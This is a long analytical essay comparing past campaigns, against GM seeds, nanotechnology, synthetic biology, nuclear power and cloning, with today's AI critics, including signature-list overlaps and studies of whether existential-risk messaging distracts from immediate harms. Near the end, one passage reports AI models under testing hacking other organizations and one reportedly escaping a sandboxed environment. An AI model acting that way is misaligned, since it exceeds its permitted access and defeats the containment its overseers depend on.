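A few organizations have campaigned against modified seeds, nanotechnology and AI in turn, but most opponents of one technology do not join the campaigns against the next. This limits how useful the earlier controversies are for understanding AI. Groups that have worked together before know which partners to trust, and they may also hold old grudges. If most of AI's critics are new to such campaigns, they have little history of trust or resentment with one another.

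### The ETC Group, from seeds to software

The ETC Group has taken on an unusually wide range of technologies. It started as the Rural Advancement Foundation International, which campaigned against corporate control of seeds. In 1998 its staff publicized an American patent on plants that would produce sterile seed, so farmers would have to buy new seed every year. They called the method "Terminator" technology, which became its common name. Monsanto promised in 1999 not to sell such seeds. The following year the members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty on protecting and using living things, recommended a moratorium.

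The organization renamed itself ETC Group in 2001 (for erosion, technology and concentration) and took up nanotechnology soon afterward. Its staff argued that several fields were merging into one, which they called BANG, for bits, atoms, neurons and genes. By 2004 they were warning of "green goo", a version of Eric Drexler's gray goo in which the runaway material is alive. Synthetic biology, in which scientists design genetic sequences on a computer and have the DNA made to order, raised both concerns, and ETC campaigned against it too. ETC Group's *Recent Reports* also covers schemes to cool the planet, industrial seaweed farms and software for farmers.

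ETC's main work on AI is recent and mostly about biology, although the "bits" in BANG could have led it to the subject early on. *'Black Box' Biotech* (Thomas, 2024) examines AI tools that generate new genetic sequences. Jim Thomas, a veteran ETC campaigner, wrote the briefing for ETC and two partners ahead of a meeting of the biodiversity treaty's members in Colombia.

A longer study by Thomas, *AI's Large Looting Models*, connects these tools to ETC's oldest complaint, biopiracy. The models need large amounts of genetic data, which gives companies a new reason to collect samples from places rich in wildlife. The companies turn what they collect into private databases, often without the consent of the people who live there and without sharing the profits. Thomas suspects that AI companies will gain more from the work than biology does, since it creates demand for their computers and improves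 their reputation. He recommends fighting biopiracy through the biodiversity treaty, the UN's seed treaty and data protection law.

He also mentions that automated design tools could help someone make a biological weapon, which is one of the AI safety camp's main fears. But he soon turns to the effect on armies, which he expects to fund the field and add to the hype. ETC Group's *Latest headlines* shows the same priorities. In August 2025 its board and staff agreed on a plan to challenge corporate concentration and the tech "broligarchy", and in April 2026 the group reported on meetings in Zambia about AI, digital farming and land rights.

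ETC is probably not typical. Its subject is new technology in general, so it can turn to whichever invention is in the news without changing its purpose. A group set up to stop pesticides or close a reactor would need a stronger reason to take up another technology.

### The politics of technology

Plows and Reinsborough (2008), in *Nanobiotechnology and Ethics*, looked at a wider set of campaigners. They drew on fieldwork among British activists between 2003 and 2006, when the fight over modified crops was fading and nanotechnology was new. The activists included environmentalists, opponents of globalization, feminists, disability rights campaigners and "watchdogs" who monitored genetic technology. They also drew on workshops, websites and press releases. They don't say how many interviews they did, but they quote three people under false names: "Alice", a genetic sequencer, "James", a journalist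 and activist against modified crops, and "Mike", a watchdog campaigner who supplies six of the eight interview quotations.

They found that these activists shared a critique, which they call the politics of technology. The activists denied that technology is neutral or can develop in only one direction. They thought companies chose what to develop to make money, and that the public heard about it too late to object. Sociologists call an account this broad a master frame, because several movements can use it at once.

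The shared critique made it easier for critics to take up a new subject. People who had opposed patents on genes could oppose patents on tiny particles, and they compared both to the enclosure of English common land. Disability campaigners who had argued that genetic screening could become eugenics "by the back door" could say the same of screening that used nanotechnology. Mike wanted to have one argument about how society controls new technologies, instead of fighting nuclear power and then genetic engineering as separate problems.

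Some of the activists hoped nanotechnology would bring better solar panels or better ways to deliver drugs, and many admitted that it confused them. They also had trouble deciding on their main complaint. At an international meeting in 2003, campaigners asked how much to focus on the technologies and how much on social justice. Plows and Reinsborough doubt that the two can be separated. AI's critics have the same dispute, which is one of the things dividing the safety camp from the ethics camp.

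Policy groups and direct-action networks differed mainly in how they worked. ETC, for example, took part in consultations for a 2004 report on nanotechnology by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The report did not support the moratorium that campaigners wanted. Networks such as Earth First! stayed out of such consultations because they thought that lobbyists and experts had already settled the agenda. In December 2004, activists dressed as angels disrupted a nanotechnology business conference in Buckinghamshire, calling themselves THRONG (The Heavenly Righteous Opposed to Nanotech Greed). They gave a "can of worms" award to a participant who had once worked for Monsanto.

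Plows and Reinsborough's study is good evidence that some opponents of genetically modified crops moved on to nanotechnology and applied the same arguments to it. It can't show how common this was, because they sought out people who were already inclined to be critical. People who had opposed modified crops and then stopped campaigning would not have been included.

### Comparing the signatures

Lists of signers offer a rough way to count the groups that move from one technology to the next. In July 2007, 44 organizations issued the *Principles for the Oversight of Nanotechnologies and Nanomaterials*. They wanted mandatory rules specific to nanotechnology and summed up their approach as "no health and safety data, no market". Several of them had rejected a voluntary framework from the chemical company DuPont a few months earlier.

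Friends of the Earth U.S., the International Center for Technology Assessment and ETC Group were among the 44, and five years later they were the contacts for a similar document, *The Principles for the Oversight of Synthetic Biology*. It had 111 signers when it came out in March 2012, but the organizers kept inviting more, and a later copy has 116.

Sixteen (36 percent) of the original 44 signers are among the 116 in the newer alliance. They include the three organizers, as well as the Center for Food Safety, the Center for Genetics and Society, and the Malaysia-based Third World Network. The other 100 signers were new. The total of 116 makes the newer alliance look larger than it was, because 20 of its signers are branches or regional bodies of Friends of the Earth, compared with three in 2007. Friends of the Earth Europe counts as a dropout in this comparison even though six of its national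 branches signed.

Five union bodies signed in 2007: the AFL-CIO, the United Steelworkers, an American bakery workers' union, the International Trade Union Confederation and the food workers' international (IUF). Only the IUF signed in 2012. This is weak evidence of a retreat by labor, because five is a very small number. If chance alone had decided which 16 of the 44 signed again, they would have included at most one union about 39 percent of the time.

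The 2012 document still addressed workers' concerns. It included a section on laboratory safety and called for protecting workers who refuse dangerous tasks. But it also demanded a moratorium on the release and commercial use of synthetic organisms and a ban on using synthetic biology to change human genes, neither of which the 2007 principles had asked for. A union that wanted safety tests might have objected to a moratorium, or it might have had few members in synthetic biology and not considered the issue.

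Groups that worked on toxic chemicals also dropped out, among them Beyond Pesticides, the Silicon Valley Toxics Coalition and Australia's National Toxics Network. Nanoparticles were arguably a chemical hazard like those they already worked on, while synthetic organisms were closer to genetically modified crops. This pattern suggests that groups take up a new technology when it involves their existing subject, and otherwise do not.

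A signature is weak evidence of commitment. Both documents carry nearly the same note that the declaration "in no manner limits or binds the signatories". An organization could sign after a brief look at an email and then do nothing more. A missing signature is even harder to interpret, because the organization may still be working on the subject. The African Centre for Biosafety signed in 2007 but not in 2012, yet under its current name, the African Centre for Biodiversity, it was one of ETC's partners on the 2024 briefing about AI.

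The overlap also depends on who sends the invitations. The same three groups were at the center of the 2012 document, and they presumably invited people they knew, which would account for some of the 36 percent.

### Three AI lists

Different organizers collected the signatures on AI. The first of the three lists below comes from the People's AI Action Plan, which the AI Now Institute and its partners launched in July 2025. They described it as a plan for "public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future, and security for all" and left the specific policies to the groups that joined. The launch announcement gave the total as more than 90 organizations but named 88. By March 2026 the total had passed 130, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *People's AI Action Plan* (2025).

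The second list comes from Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), a letter to Congress dated December 8. Food & Water Watch is an American environmental group that had signed the synthetic biology principles. The third list comes from the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 and includes the organizations that the Future of Life Institute had added by May.

| List | Organizations | Also signed in 2007 | Also signed in 2012 |
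|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic biology principles, 2012 | 116 | 16 | (same list) |
| People's AI Action Plan, 2025 | 88 | 2 | 2 |
| Data center letter, 2025 | More than 230 | 3 | 4 |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 | More than 200 | 1 | 0 |

Together, the three AI lists include five of the 44 groups from 2007, or 11 percent: the Center for Biological Diversity, the American branches of Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace, the Science and Environmental Health Network, and the Center for Study of Responsive Law, which Ralph Nader founded. Because two of the AI lists concern American policy, it is fairer to count only the 21 groups from 2007 that were identifiably American. That raises the share to 24 percent, but 16 of the 21 are still absent.

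None of the five union bodies from 2007 appears under its own name, though the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute signed the declaration. Four other unions joined the People's AI Action Plan: the teachers' union, the professors' union, the Service Employees and the Writers Guild of America East. No union signed the data center letter.

ETC, the best-known example of a group moving between technologies, is not on any of the AI lists, although it has not ignored AI. Because the table counts only signatures, it probably understates how much groups move. It also doesn't show whether a missing group refused to sign or never received the letter. About 50 signers of the data center letter are from New York State, which may reflect Food & Water Watch's contacts more than where people object to data centers.

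The AI lists also share few signers with one another. Ten organizations signed both the People's AI Action Plan and the declaration, including the American Federation of Teachers and Public Citizen. Three signed both the plan and the data center letter. Only Progressive Democrats of America clearly signed both the letter and the declaration, although a North Carolina environmental justice group may have signed both under slightly different names.

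### By way of electricity, water and genes

Most of the older critics began criticizing AI because it involved something they already opposed. The data center letter says that tripling the number of data centers would use as much electricity as 30 million households and as much water as 18.5 million. It blames data centers for rising electricity bills and more pollution from fossil fuels. It also mentions lost jobs and economic concentration, but not AI escaping human control. Most of its arguments would apply equally well to cryptocurrency mining facilities, which the letter also objects to.

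At least seven of the groups that signed took their names from fights over reactors or nuclear waste, including Nuclear Watch South and Citizens' Resistance at Fermi Two. Fermi Two is a reactor near Detroit, on the same site as the one whose permit the United Auto Workers contested in 1956. At least a dozen other groups took their names from campaigns against pipelines, fracking or fossil fuels. These groups know how to fight a power company over a site, and they can use that experience against data centers. Some may also find themselves opposing nuclear power again, now that technology companies are paying to restart reactors.

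The campaign has since grown. In June 2026, more than 520 organizations repeated the demand and a new national coalition started work, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth signed again. A coordinator for Physicians for Social Responsibility in Pennsylvania called for "a precautionary approach", the principle behind both earlier documents. MediaJustice, which had joined the People's AI Action Plan, also backed the moratorium. The AI Now Institute's guide for campaigners recommends Food & Water Watch's demand as a model. Data centers have given environmental groups and part of the AI ethics camp a reason to work together.

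European opponents of modified crops took up AI because of its use in genetic engineering, as ETC did. Testbiotech's *The convergence of genetic engineering and AI* (2026) covers the risks to wild plants and animals from new organisms designed with the help of AI. It comes as the European Union is debating looser rules for some modified plants. Franziska Achterberg of Save Our Seeds told GMWatch that generative AI would add its own faults, such as hallucinations, to the existing weaknesses of gene editing. All three organizations had signed the 2012 principles. They see AI mainly as another reason to regulate gene editing strictly.

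The declaration is the only one of the three AI documents that demands a ban on superintelligence, and it attracted almost none of the older critics. Those it did attract came mostly through Nader's network of consumer groups. The signers include his Center for Study of Responsive Law and Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, who previously ran Essential Action, another signer of the 2007 principles. The declaration also has a link to the cloning debate through one signer, The New Atlantis, a conservative journal that published Leon Kass on "ageless bodies" in its first issue in 2003.

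Two of the hundreds of signers also have links to nanotechnology, but they took the technology's promise seriously. One works for the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to promote and prepare for nanotechnology. The other, the physicist Mark Gubrud, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about nanotechnology and war. Two people are weak evidence, but they fit the history of the AI safety camp, whose early members included technological optimists who became frightened.

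Most of the older groups have so far not joined the campaign against superintelligence, which is odd in one respect because its demand resembles their own. The 2007 signers wanted companies to prove that a nanomaterial was safe before selling it, and the 2026 signers want scientists to agree that superintelligence would be safe before anyone builds it. Both demands put the burden of proof on the developer. The safety camp may have borrowed the idea or arrived at it independently, since drug regulators have worked this way for decades and the declaration compares chatbots to drugs.

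## Does one concern crowd out another?

The ethics camp's complaint that warnings about extinction are a distraction covers what Roytburg and Miller list as talent, funding and attention, but one of these can shift without the others. Newspapers can fill their front pages with killer robots while foundations keep funding research into biased software, and foundations can change their priorities without newspaper readers noticing. For a campaign, talent mostly means organizers' time, which is especially hard to share because a volunteer who spends an evening calling people about missiles can't spend the same evening calling them about a reactor.

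One concern can crowd out another only if both depend on the same readers, donors or volunteers. If they don't, the risk of extinction from AI could get much more attention without setting back anyone working on bias.

### Four pages out of eighty

Nanotechnology is the closest parallel, because its critics worried about an ordinary hazard and a speculative catastrophe at the same time. The hazard was that particles already on sale, in sunscreens for example, might be toxic. The catastrophe, known as gray goo, involved the molecule-sized machines in Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, which could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If they escaped and could feed on ordinary matter, they would keep doubling in number until they ran out of it. Ball's *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* cites an estimate that they could turn every living thing on Earth to goo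 in three or four hours.

Few people outside the field noticed Drexler's warning until Bill Joy's essay in 2000. Joy thought researchers should consider giving up some technologies, or at least pausing work on them. According to the science journalist Roger Highfield, the popular press became excited only in 2003, when the warnings reached Prince Charles.

News reports traced the prince's concern partly to *The Big Down*, an 80-page report by the ETC Group. Newspapers put gray goo on their front pages. *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince*, ETC's response to the headlines, points out that only four pages of the report dealt with the kind of manufacturing that could lead to gray goo. ETC had also written about jobs, monopolies and the health effects of nanoparticles.

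Drexler also argued about these machines with Richard Smalley, in an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003. Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, held that the machines could not work. To control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to hold all the atoms around the reaction, and its "fat fingers" would not fit into the space. They would also be "sticky fingers", bonding with the atoms they carried and failing to release them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build things. Smalley replied that those machines need water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make, and he accused Drexler of scaring children. The exchange offered nothing useful to people worried about factory workers inhaling carbon particles.

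### Who changed the subject

By the summer of 2004 the argument had moved to toxic particles. Toxicologists had reported that carbon nanotubes, tiny hollow threads of carbon, damaged the lungs of rats and mice. In May, Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, published a report comparing the risks of nanotubes with those of asbestos. Rip and van Amerom, in *Emerging De Facto Agendas Surrounding Nanotechnology*, consider this the point when the balance shifted irreversibly. Insurers had paid out enormous sums over asbestos, so the comparison was hard to dismiss as an environmentalists' scare story.

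Drexler retreated in June. He and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in a paper called *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that making things from molecules would not require free-roaming, self-copying machines. A fixed factory the size of a desktop appliance could make them, and it could no more spread out of control than a printer could. Someone might still build a runaway machine on purpose, but it would be difficult, and Phoenix and Drexler thought cheap new weapons were a more pressing danger. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "gray goo".

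The prince followed in July with a newspaper article of his own. According to ETC Group's *The Precautionary Prince II* (2004), he set gray goo aside and asked who would own and control the technology. He also mentioned the possibility of a disaster like thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. A scientist complained in Physics World of another "extraordinary media fuss". That scientist belonged to a working group of the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, which published its report on nanotechnology later that month. The group saw no sign that anyone would build self-copying machines in the foreseeable future. It recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals and that companies avoid releasing loose ones into the environment until scientists knew more.

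Drexler's retreat probably did not cause the change, since the Swiss Re report came first. ETC deserves some credit for raising toxicity early, but it had little success making toxicity the main story until toxicologists and an insurer said similar things. Rip and van Amerom may give Swiss Re too much credit, because the comparison with asbestos depended on the toxicologists' work.

### Did gray goo help?

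In 2003 the complaint about distraction came from the technology's defenders. *Nanotechnology* (2003), an article in the British online magazine Spiked, accused green campaigners of drawing scientists into research on "mythical risks". ETC complained in turn that industry and some scientists were dismissing the prince's concerns as pulp fiction. Such dismissals are the most plausible way gray goo could have hurt work on toxicity, because a company that did not want to discuss its particles could talk about imaginary robots instead and make all the critics look foolish.

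Headlines about gray goo also helped to produce an official report that was largely about other subjects, including toxicity. The physicist Richard Jones recounts in *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology* that the British government commissioned the Royal Society study in response to nanotechnology's growing media profile, which the prince had done much to raise. The headlines may not have been enough by themselves. Kearnes, Macnaghten and Wilsdon (2006), in *Governing at the Nanoscale*, describe how anxious policymakers were to stop nanotechnology becoming "the next GM". Without the recent defeat over GM crops, the government might have waited for the fuss to pass.

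The press never paid much attention to either danger. Sharon Friedman and Brenda Egolf found only 71 American and 50 British newspaper articles on health and environmental risks from 2000 to 2004, according to the Wilson Center's *Nanotechnology Doesn't Make News*. Coverage then grew. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Nanotechnology Regulators Make News* gives 36 American stories focused on risk in 2005 and 57 in 2006. If gray goo had made the public tired of the subject, coverage of risk should have fallen. When researchers had members of the public discuss nanotechnology between 2005 and 2007, the concerns Jones reports were about toxic particles and who controls new technology.

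Funding came more slowly. The Royal Society's working group wanted a dedicated research center on the hazards of nanoparticles, but the government declined to pay for one. The government's own science advisers found in 2007 that it had spent an average of about £600,000 a year on such research over five years. The United States government reported spending about $35 million on the health and environmental effects of nanotechnology in 2005 and about $90 million in 2010, still only about a twentieth of its nanotechnology budget. Fear of gray goo can hardly explain the shortfall, since officials had stopped worrying about it by then. They preferred to fund research that promised new products.

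The speculative concern was the one crowded out. Drexler's supporters had wanted Congress to order a study of whether his kind of manufacturing was possible, but the law enacted in December 2003 required a study of a much more modest question.

### From reactors to missiles

Around 1980, American opponents of nuclear power shifted their attention from the local hazard of reactors to the threat that nuclear war posed to civilization. In September 1979, six months after the accident at Three Mile Island, about 200,000 people attended a rally against nuclear power in New York. In June 1982, perhaps a million gathered there to support a "freeze", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

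Many organizers worked against both nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Helen Caldicott revived Physicians for Social Responsibility in the late 1970s with warnings about reactors, but by the early 1980s its doctors were mainly describing what a bomb would do to an American city. In California, members of the Abalone Alliance blockaded the Diablo Canyon reactor in 1981, and some of them helped organize a blockade of the Livermore weapons laboratory the following year.

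This is better evidence of crowding out than anything in the nanotechnology case, because the two causes needed the same people's free time. The freeze campaign also left nuclear power out of its demands, which made it easier for supporters of reactors to join. But circumstances had changed too. Utilities had stopped ordering reactors, so campaigners had fewer new sites to fight over. NATO had decided to put new missiles in western Europe, and Ronald Reagan had taken office promising a military build-up. An activist who concluded that nuclear war had become more likely had a good reason to change causes.

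The activists who left the campaign against nuclear power were mostly those who could choose their cause. People who lived near reactors had less choice, and opponents of the Shoreham plant on Long Island kept campaigning until 1989, when the state and the utility agreed to close it before it had operated commercially. By the same reasoning, a national AI campaigner might switch from data centers to superintelligence, but a family living beside a data center probably wouldn't.

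Critics kept arguing about what to emphasize after they turned to nuclear weapons. The sociologist Robert Benford studied these arguments in *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* (1993), drawing on fieldwork among groups in Austin, Texas. He found disputes about what to blame, what to do, and resonance (how to present the danger so that people will act). The disputes helped to end some organizations. They used up money and effort in some cases and concentrated them in others. They split some groups into factions, made others more united, and led different groups to work on different messages. Benford studied one movement, largely in one city, so his work shows the effects such disputes can have but not how common those effects are.

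AI's critics now disagree about which messages mobilize people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centered on extinction have not produced sustained mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They find that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. The nuclear freeze campaign fits their explanation poorly, since it filled Central Park while warning of mass death. But everyone in the park knew what had happened at Hiroshima, and no comparable event has shown people what losing control of AI would look like. If safety groups act on these findings, their organizers will spend more time on immediate harms, the reverse of the crowding out that the ethics camp complains about.

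### What 10,800 people said

The claim about public attention is the easiest to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments they ran in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential threats from AI. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

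Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. In May they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In June they rated all three: capability, likelihood and impact.

The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Even so, people in the June experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The test of distraction is what the existential headlines did to ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group:

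| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
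| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing many hypotheses at once, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only the first change meets that threshold, and it goes against the distraction claim, since reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of immediate harm. The fall in perceived impact in May fits the claim and only just misses the threshold, but it did not recur in June. The study's title is therefore a little too strong, while the statement in the text that Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction is about right.

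The questions also made distraction hard to detect, because respondents could give every danger a ten, whereas the ethics camp's complaint is about limited resources. Respondents answered after reading five headlines, which is very different from following the news for a year. Hoes and Gilardi also acknowledge that the capability question may not have separated how likely a harm was from how bad it would be.

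*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary published on a forum popular with the safety camp, cites the experiments as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments can't show that about funding or lawmaking, because foundations have limited money and congressional committees have limited time, so both have to turn things down, while survey respondents don't.

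### Newspapers, grants and hearings

Existential risk takes up a small part of the news about AI's dangers. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used an AI model to sort 16,312 English-language articles on AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6 percent) covered societal risks such as job loss and political deception, and about a third covered legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 percent and environmental risks in 1.86 percent. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent against 6.8 percent).

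These shares are approximate, because the model clearly misclassified about 15 percent of a test sample. They also cover the whole period together, so they can't show whether stories about bias became less common in the spring of 2023, when the extinction warnings were most prominent. But a subject that appears in one article in fourteen leaves most of the coverage free for other subjects.

Grants are harder to compare, partly because the camps have different donors. The Ford and MacArthur foundations have supported ethics groups, and Ford's next grants to two of them after the 2023 warnings about extinction were larger. It gave Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute $1 million over three years in 2021, then $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33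 million over three. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. In October 2025, a group of ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, started a $500 million program called Humanity AI. Foundations might have given more without the warnings, but there is no sign that their funding collapsed.

Crowding out is more likely in government funding, because both camps want money from the same treasuries. Britain created its AI Safety Institute in 2023, largely out of concern about the most advanced systems, and the institute also studied effects on society. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That was a loss for the ethics camp, but the ministers' stated priorities were weapons, cyberattacks and crime, which are different from the risk of extinction.

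Reports by AI committees in 18 American states gave more space to AI's benefits than to its risks of any kind, according to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). Eleven of the reports (61 percent) mentioned discrimination or toxic content, but none mentioned the risk of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. That risk appeared in 48 percent of the academic works used for comparison.

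Talk of AI's benefits also dominated in Washington. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and concluded that present harms received too little attention. She attributes this to industry witnesses and senators who talked about AI's enormous promise, its inevitability and the need to stay ahead of China. The same talk worked against the safety camp. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, said he did not expect a pause because companies were in a gold rush. Leach identified themes but did not measure how much time was spent on each.

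A more elaborate version of the diversion argument holds that talk of extinction lets technology executives dominate debates about AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, disputes that such talk is the cause. It argues that the executives were already rich and powerful, and would probably have been prominent in any debate about regulating their companies.

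More recent events in Congress only partly fit either camp's account. At a House roundtable in April 2026, members worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, AI-generated pornography of real people, and "destruction", according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). In August, a letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) requested hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies after OpenAI and Anthropic announced that models they were testing had hacked other organizations. One of OpenAI's models had reportedly escaped a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. For the safety camp, this was an early case of AI escaping control, but it was also a harm that had already occurred and for which a company could be held responsible, so a single hearing could address both camps' concerns.

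## Can alliances of left and right last? Cloning and life extension

When Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke at the same event in September 2026, Curi called them unlikely allies, but there had been stranger alliances in Washington. In March 2002 Jeremy Rifkin, a left-wing critic of biotechnology, joined a vice president of the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group, at a press conference in support of a ban on human cloning, according to the Office of Sen. Sam Brownback's *Broad Coalition Supports Brownback-Landrieu Cloning Ban* (2002). Within months many of Rifkin's allies had stopped supporting the ban. Some of the same writers also argued about whether people should try to live much longer, but that debate never produced an alliance.

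### The argument against living much longer

Life extension means slowing or reversing ageing so that people live far beyond the usual span. Its best-known critic was Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher. In his 2001 First Things essay, *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, he admitted that Judaism, his own tradition, treats long life as a reward for righteousness. But he thought people with unlimited time would have less reason to do anything in particular today, and would take their work and attachments less seriously. He also thought they would have little use for children, who are supposed to replace them, and would be less willing to risk their lives for something better.

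First Things' *Indefinite Longevity (or the Dilemma of Vampires)* points out a difficulty with this view. People have accepted death because they had no choice. If medicine let them live indefinitely, they would have to choose to die for the sake of love or great work, which is a lot to ask of anyone.

Other critics worried more about society. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist, argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that institutions change partly because old people die. If people stopped dying, bosses and dictators could stay in their positions for many more decades and keep the opinions they had formed when young. The bioethicist Daniel Callahan, a founder of the Hastings Center, thought a longer life would solve none of the world's problems. The environmentalist Bill McKibben argued in *Enough* (2003) that people who no longer died would cut themselves off from their ancestors and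 from the rest of nature.

The President's Council on Bioethics, under Kass, collected many of these arguments in *Beyond Therapy*. Its members feared that anti-ageing medicine would treat a whole and healthy human life as a condition to cure. They did not propose a law against the research.

Bioethics Today's *Living Forever as Leon Kass* complained that Kass had shown only that he himself would not enjoy living forever, not why a longer life would be less human. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist who wants people to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, answered the critics from the left. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he argued that adults should be free to use such treatments and that governments should make them safe and available to everyone. This answers the complaint that only the rich would live long, but not Fukuyama's objection, because a treatment everyone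 could afford would slow the turnover of generations even more.

Hughes has not changed his mind. In a September 2026 address in London, *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy*, he urged democratic movements to take control of AI, biotechnology and robotics, though he also listed existential risk from AI among current threats.

Little evidence supports Kass's prediction. American life expectancy rose by about thirty years in the twentieth century, and nobody has shown that Americans became less serious as a result. But much of that gain came from fewer deaths in childhood, so it is a poor guide to what living to 150 would do.

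### Clergy against patents

Rifkin had helped to build an earlier alliance. In May 1995 nearly 200 religious leaders called for an end to patents on human genes and on animals, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Faiths Unite to Oppose Patents on Life Forms*. They included Southern Baptists, Methodists, Jews, Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists. Ninety-one were Catholic bishops, according to *An Introduction to Genes and Patents* by Friend, one of the bishops who spoke for the campaign.

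They argued that God had made living things, so no company could have invented them. The Methodist bishop Kenneth Carder also made an argument that did not depend on religion. The chemists who identified oxygen never claimed to own it, he said, only processes that used it, and genes should be treated the same way. The industry replied that nobody would invest in risky research without patents. Alexander Capron, an ethics expert at a law school, accused the campaigners of misusing people's deference to religious authority.

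The appeal's organizers included longtime opponents of biotechnology, but many signers had never spoken about it. BioCentury's *The potential for a bigger agenda* (1995) suggested that ambiguous wording helped bring them together. They never had to find out how much they disagreed. Six weeks later, BioCentury's *No aiding and abetting* (1995) described the campaign as a "small flare-up" that politicians had barely noticed. The industry's trade association was deliberately keeping quiet.

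In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent a human gene merely by isolating it, which is close to what Carder had argued. But scientists, doctors and patients had brought that case, so the clergy's alliance deserves little credit for the ruling.

### Two reasons for one ban

Cloning tested an alliance of this kind much more severely, because Congress was preparing to vote. Scientists distinguished reproductive cloning, which would produce a baby, from research cloning, which would produce an embryo for the laboratory. Taking stem cells from an embryo destroys it, but scientists hoped to grow the cells into new tissue to treat diseases such as Parkinson's and diabetes.

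Religious conservatives wanted to ban both kinds of cloning because they regarded the embryo as a human life. They had tried in 1998, with no visible help from the left, and failed to end a Senate filibuster. In July 2001 the House passed a ban on both by 265 to 162. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003* counts 63 Democrats in favor. Most came from conservative or blue-collar districts, but twelve were liberals, eight of them with perfect voting records on abortion rights.

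On January 23, 2002, Rifkin published a statement in support of such a ban from some 65 people (counts vary from 64 to 68), most of them on the left. The Foundation on Economic Trends' *Statement in Support of Legislation to Prohibit Cloning* (2001) gives the text, in which the signers acknowledge that they may differ on "reproductive issues". They feared that researchers would pay women to undergo risky hormone treatment for their eggs. They also objected to patents on cloned embryos and to a commercial form of eugenics. Several signers came from the fight over genetically modified crops, including a genetic engineering campaigner at Greenpeace. The writer Naomi Klein, who would speak at the People's AI Assembly in 2026, also signed.

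Rifkin expected the alliance to last. In The Nation's *Fusion Biopolitics*, he predicted that social conservatives would increasingly break with free-market libertarians over biotechnology, and that left-wing activists would increasingly break with social democratic parties. The conservative writer Wesley J. Smith welcomed the help of "leftist activists" in the Washington Examiner's *Strange Clonefellows*. He also quoted Rifkin as being "very uncomfortable" with some of his new partners. Smith is on the Foundation's list of signers, which suggests the left's contribution was smaller than it looked.

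### The signers back out

*Sins of Petition*, published in The American Prospect that spring, describes a reporter's calls to the signers. The historian Howard Zinn asked how stem cells differ from cloned embryos, then said he regretted signing. Michael Lerner, editor of the Jewish magazine *Tikkun*, said he had endorsed more than he believed. Two academics could not remember signing.

Some of them moved to a more moderate position. The Center for Genetics and Society, which supports abortion rights, collected about 100 signatures for a permanent ban on reproductive cloning and a moratorium on research cloning. Judy Norsigian, a co-author of the feminist health manual *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, organized women's health advocates to support a five-year moratorium. She said her concern had "nothing to do with the moral status of the embryo" (Leonard 2002, *Coalition Urges a Ban on All Human Cloning*).

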